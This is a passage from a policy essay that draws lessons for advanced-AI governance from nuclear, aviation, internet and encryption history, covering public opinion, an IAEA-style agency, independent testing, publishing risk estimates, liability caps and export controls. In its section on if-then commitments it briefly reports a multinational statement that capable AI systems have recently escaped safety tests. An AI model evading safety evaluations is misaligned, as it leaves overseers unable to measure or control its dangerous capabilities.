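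Concern about advanced systems is the hardest to measure. Two thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, but they may think so because they fear losing their jobs or because they fear losing control of the machines. Lasher won the New York primary while supporting strict rules for advanced models, but his win does not show that voters chose him for that reason. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reported that Americans were willing to vote against candidates over AI, but the institute had campaigned against preemption, and in November very few people named AI as the reason for their vote.

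### Did the accelerationists bring it on themselves?

The timing suggests that pro-acceleration advocacy did not cause the public's unease. Pew found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in summer 2023, before Andreessen published his manifesto and two years before Leading the Future existed. The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a much more likely cause. The figure then stayed between 50 and 52 per cent while the advocates won most of their victories in Washington. Gallup's figures moved more. The share who thought AI does more harm than good fell to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. That rise coincided with the super PACs' campaign, but also with layoffs that companies blamed on AI and with the spread of data centres.

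The advocates had a clearer effect on what people noticed. Axios concluded that the industry's money had made AI a more visible issue for voters, and Leading the Future's attacks helped turn a Manhattan legislator into a national figure. The industry's warnings may have shaped public opinion as much as its optimism did. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in the *Newsweek* discussion that executives' public talk of job losses and other dangers had reinforced people's anxieties, adding to an older distrust of social media companies.

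The reaction against AI grew out of many smaller grievances rather than a single accident, whereas support for building more nuclear plants had held up until Three Mile Island. This makes it harder for the industry to end the reaction by fixing one fault, and it gives legislators less guidance. After the Meudon crash, French officials could write rules about axles and locked doors, but Congress can't tell from voters' anger about electricity bills what to require of an AI model.

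## Which lessons apply to advanced AI

Voters' anger gives legislators little guidance on AI models, so people who write about AI policy often turn to history, especially that of nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works use very different parts of it, from physicists' attempts to keep fission research secret before 1945 to today's safety rules for power stations. Hatz argues that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because it provides warnings about what fails and makes ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. The warnings are more useful, because a proposal worth discussing may still be a bad idea.

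Writers also disagree about which lessons to draw from the nuclear record. In The National Interest, Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, credit the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 with helping the United States innovate and lead safely for generations. They conclude that a country facing a powerful rival needs clear, centralised rules that encourage business. The act did get private reactors built quickly, but within twenty years the regulator they admire had lost so much authority that Congress abolished it.

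Roehrlich, the IAEA's historian, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that regulating a technology is also a way of claiming leadership in it. Eisenhower's 1953 proposal, for example, helped justify developing nuclear technology despite its risks. Her point fits the American government's AI testing centre, which evaluates dangerous capabilities and also works to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

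### An IAEA for AI?

In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, both suggested an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI reached agreed thresholds. But Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that neither the United States nor China signed, and without them inspectors could not reach most of the leading developers.

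Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the two technologies are too different to govern the same way. Nuclear inspectors count material such as plutonium, which a country cannot copy, whereas a trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who obtains it can copy in minutes. Private companies also build nearly all the important models. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. AI models also change within months, while the IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima and carried out its first inspection five years after that.

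AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that AI has no counterpart to uranium. Advanced chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company makes most of them, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. But smugglers have taken large numbers of chips to China, and better algorithms can partly make up for having fewer chips. The article also argues that a country's first nuclear bomb transforms its position at once, while AI becomes more valuable gradually. It recommends standards bodies like the one for civil aviation instead.

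Supporters of inspection have a partial answer. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, who thought governments might verify an AI treaty about as well as they verify nuclear ones if they focused on chips and developed the methods in time. Monitoring chips could help them detect very large training runs, but it would not help much once a developer had released a model's weights, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

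Klyman and Piliero also say that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, which AI lacks. Roehrlich disagrees, because most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line lay, and India's 1974 nuclear explosion supports her. But inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and nobody has an equally reliable measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

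A blog series on Atoms for Peace, co-written by Hatz and also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses on this difficulty. Eisenhower offered technology in exchange for limits on weapons, but AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" version to limit. The series proposes "if-then commitments", under which developers continue until tests find a dangerous capability that everyone agreed on beforehand. These commitments handle rapid change better than a treaty listing particular models would, but they depend entirely on the tests, and the 21 countries claim in their statement that capable systems have recently escaped safety tests.

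Which lessons apply to advanced AI may depend on how dangerous it proves, how much it costs to build and whether governments can monitor what it requires. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer thinks an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency could suit AI if the technology proves very dangerous, remains expensive to build and depends on physical goods that governments can monitor. If it is dangerous but cheap, he looks to genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on limits among themselves. The newest models are currently expensive to train, but cheaper imitations follow, so controls on chips can delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it permanently.

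### Aviation and the early internet

Historians write about failed canals and melted reactors partly because they failed, so lessons drawn only from such cases will exaggerate the dangers of optimism. Studying technologies that turned out well can help correct this. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) raise a related problem: the Baruch Plan is a single case, whose outcome one large shock might have changed. They therefore advise readers to learn more from how people made decisions at each stage than from the outcome.

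American aviation is the best counterexample to the claim that one agency should never both promote and regulate. From 1926 the secretary of commerce had a duty both to foster air commerce and to license pilots and aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later had a similar duty. Congress removed promotion from the FAA's mission only in 1996, after an airliner crash in Florida killed 110 people. By then flying had been getting safer for decades.

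Airlines had a strong reason to care about safety because crashes publicly killed their own customers. Crashes were also common enough for engineers to learn from them. Since 1967 a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, has investigated accidents and published its findings, including criticism of the FAA. The FAA still depended on industry after it lost its duty to promote aviation. It let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

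The early internet is a better example for market optimists than nuclear power. Vermeer calls it close to a best case. The American government paid for the research, became an early customer and then handed the main network to private companies in 1995. It left engineers to set the standards openly among themselves. But nobody at the start saw an obvious threat to human life, whereas researchers have worried about dangerous AI from the beginning. Vermeer therefore recommends the internet's model only for AI that poses little risk.

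He also sees the internet as an example of the Collingridge dilemma. The scholar David Collingridge observed that a technology is easy to change before its effects are known, but hard to change by the time they are clear. Social media followed that course. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, and in December 2025 Australia, worried about harm to children, barred under-16s from the main platforms.

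### Keeping promoters and supervisors apart

If an agency's findings could stop a technology, officials who benefit from the technology's spread should not control those findings. This lesson applies most directly to the decision about where to put the American AI testing centre. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. The centre's current name follows a promise by President Trump. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported that promise and his support for industry self-regulation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes talks in Congress about moving the centre to the energy, war or state department.

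The centre can do little harm as a regulator while companies take part voluntarily. That could change under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to summaries from Trahan's office, the centre would stay in the Commerce Department, under a director the secretary appoints, and would license the private auditors that every large developer would have to hire. A commerce secretary eager for faster growth could then influence who audits the companies.

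The IAEA's experience offers one reason to give a single agency the duties of both promoting and controlling a technology. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model*, consider what AI policy can learn from the IAEA's dual mission, though Hatz's review lists them among those who warn against copying any single institution. Promotion helped the IAEA because it had to attract members. A national regulator doesn't need to attract the companies in its territory because it has legal authority over them. The argument is therefore much stronger for an international AI agency than for an American one, except while testing remains voluntary, since the American agency must then persuade companies to take part.

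Britain's AI Security Institute complicates the case for separating AI oversight from promotion. It belongs to a ministry that also promotes AI, yet Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic credit it with finding several weaknesses in recent models and credit the American centre with none. The British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. In 2026 the White House weakened the American centre more than the Commerce Department's growth mission did. In April it removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, and presidential advisers largely bypassed the centre in later decisions about which models to restrict.

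A narrower version of the lesson still applies. A testing office can share a ministry with promoters if it has money and skilled staff, but someone outside that ministry should investigate serious failures and publish the results, as aviation's accident board does. Moving the testing office out of the ministry would not have protected Burns, since the president can also dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

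### Publishing unwelcome estimates

The Atomic Energy Commission's suppressed accident study also suggests that officials who rely on a risk estimate when they let a technology go ahead should publish the estimate and its uncertainty. For AI, this bears on whether the government's own tests of American models should stay secret.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary system for assessing models with advanced hacking abilities before release. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the benchmark will be classified and that the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models cross the threshold. Days later, officials told the testing centre to pause its public reports, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.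 The pause was incomplete, since the centre's website has since listed reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Reports on Chinese models are the easiest for an American agency to publish because they don't embarrass American companies.

Some Republicans also want more openness. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish, arguing that its reports help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (letter reproduced in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The centre's earlier practice was not very open either, as its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

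Secrecy is easier to justify for advanced AI than it was for the reactor study in 1965. That study would not have taught anyone how to cause an accident, but a detailed report on an AI model's hacking skills might help a hacker. Hickok accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but not the result. An agency could still publish its overall judgement, how confident it is and whether its own experts disagreed.

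Of the five lessons, the one about publishing risk estimates applies best to advanced AI. It holds even if AI has no counterpart to uranium, and whether a company or a state builds the technology. The Commission lost more trust by hiding its second accident study than by publishing its first, though publication can't guarantee public trust and an alarming estimate may turn out to be wrong.

### Liability caps with duties attached

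A law that limits what AI developers must pay for a disaster should also require the precautions that the limit discourages. Suppose a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and a $5 million testing programme would halve that chance. The programme would reduce expected damage by $25 million, but if the developer's liability were capped below $10 billion, it would reduce the developer's expected payout by less than $5 million.

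| | Without testing | With testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage to everyone | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Expected cost to a developer with a $1 billion cap | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |

The testing is well worth its price to the public, but the company would spend $5 million to save half a million. Abolishing the cap would not always solve this. A company worth $2 billion can't pay more than that even with no cap, so the tests would save it only $1 million. Small developers therefore need legal duties or compulsory insurance whether or not there is a cap.

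Hatz's review found one work, by Cristian Trout, that uses nuclear liability law as a model for AI catastrophes. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed an alternative with no cap on liability, in which courts would award extra damages after smaller accidents to reflect the disaster that might have happened.

Aviation is a better precedent than the Price–Anderson Act, which gave careless and careful reactor operators the same liability cap. A 1929 treaty limited what airlines owed passengers on international flights, but it presumed the airline was at fault and lifted the limit for wilful misconduct. Under a 1999 treaty, an airline can limit its liability for a death only by proving that it was not negligent. In 2025, US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting AI developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if the developers published technical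 documentation, which is a much lighter duty than passing a safety test.

The arithmetic behind this lesson holds for any technology, but AI may not need a cap, since developers have raised enormous sums without one.

### Conditions on exports

Canada and the United States helped India build a reactor without securing a right to inspect it. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues more generally that trade under Atoms for Peace helped other countries gain the ability to make bomb fuel sooner. A supplier that can check or withdraw its exports should settle the conditions before delivery. The United States will have to decide on these conditions for its programme to export packages of chips, models and software, some of which are much easier to control than others.

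| What the supplier provides | Can the supplier check its use? | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor that runs on local fuel | Only if the buyer admits inspectors | No |
| Enriched reactor fuel | Largely, with inspectors | It can stop further deliveries |
| Advanced AI chips | With difficulty | It can stop further sales and support |
| Access to a model on the supplier's computers | Largely | Yes, at once |
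| A model's weights, for download | No | No |

Access to a hosted model is easier to control than any reactor was, but a downloaded model is harder to control. The lesson therefore applies to hosted models and partly to chips. For published weights, the only effective decision is one made before release.

Control can also drive buyers away. In June 2026 the American government abruptly blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The European AI Forum, an industry group, responded in *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) by demanding a summit on European technological independence. India had likewise turned to France when American law threatened its supply of reactor fuel. Buyers will probably accept conditions they know in advance more readily than a sudden cut-off, though some will choose a supplier that sets no conditions.

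The history of encryption shows the risks of controls that are too broad. According to Vermeer, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition for about two decades. Determined foreigners obtained it anyway, American software companies lost sales, and the weaker versions made for export left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

### Neglect, caution and stagnation

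A government that has no working system of oversight when something alarming happens is likely to impose a blunt restriction. The best evidence from AI is the block on Anthropic's models. On 2 June 2026, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump credited American leadership in AI partly to his refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". Less than two weeks later, his administration had cut off foreign users' access to the models. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among advisers and business leaders, in which the government's own technical evaluations seem to have had little influence.

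AI companies may expect something similar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* predicts that they will join voluntary testing, if only to forestall more invasive rules later. But neglect does not always bring a crackdown. France built its reactors without an independent regulator and never banned them, and most of the rules on selling shares stayed the same after the Panama scandal. The local votes against data centres were also more about electricity and water than about the lack of rules for AI models. This lesson is the weakest of the five as a prediction and is more useful as a reason to prepare.

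Accelerationists draw the opposite lesson, that early caution leads to lasting stagnation. On this view, a regulator that fears blame for accidents has little reason to drop a rule that is no longer needed. Encryption supports this better than nuclear power does, because reactor orders collapsed largely for other reasons. Controls on encryption stayed in place long after banks and online shops began to need it.

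Genetic engineering shows that caution can also be temporary. In the 1970s, scientists worried that altered microbes might spread cancer and voluntarily stopped certain experiments. After a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975, they resumed work under safety guidelines, which officials relaxed as the evidence grew more reassuring. Unlike AI developers, these researchers were a small community that broadly agreed on the danger. Vermeer notes that AI developers promptly ignored a call for a pause in 2023.

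Congress can respond to both worries by building expertise before an emergency and setting dates for reviewing the rules. The testing centre has about $15 million this year, and the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's restriction on state laws would last three years, after which Congress would have to decide whether to renew it.
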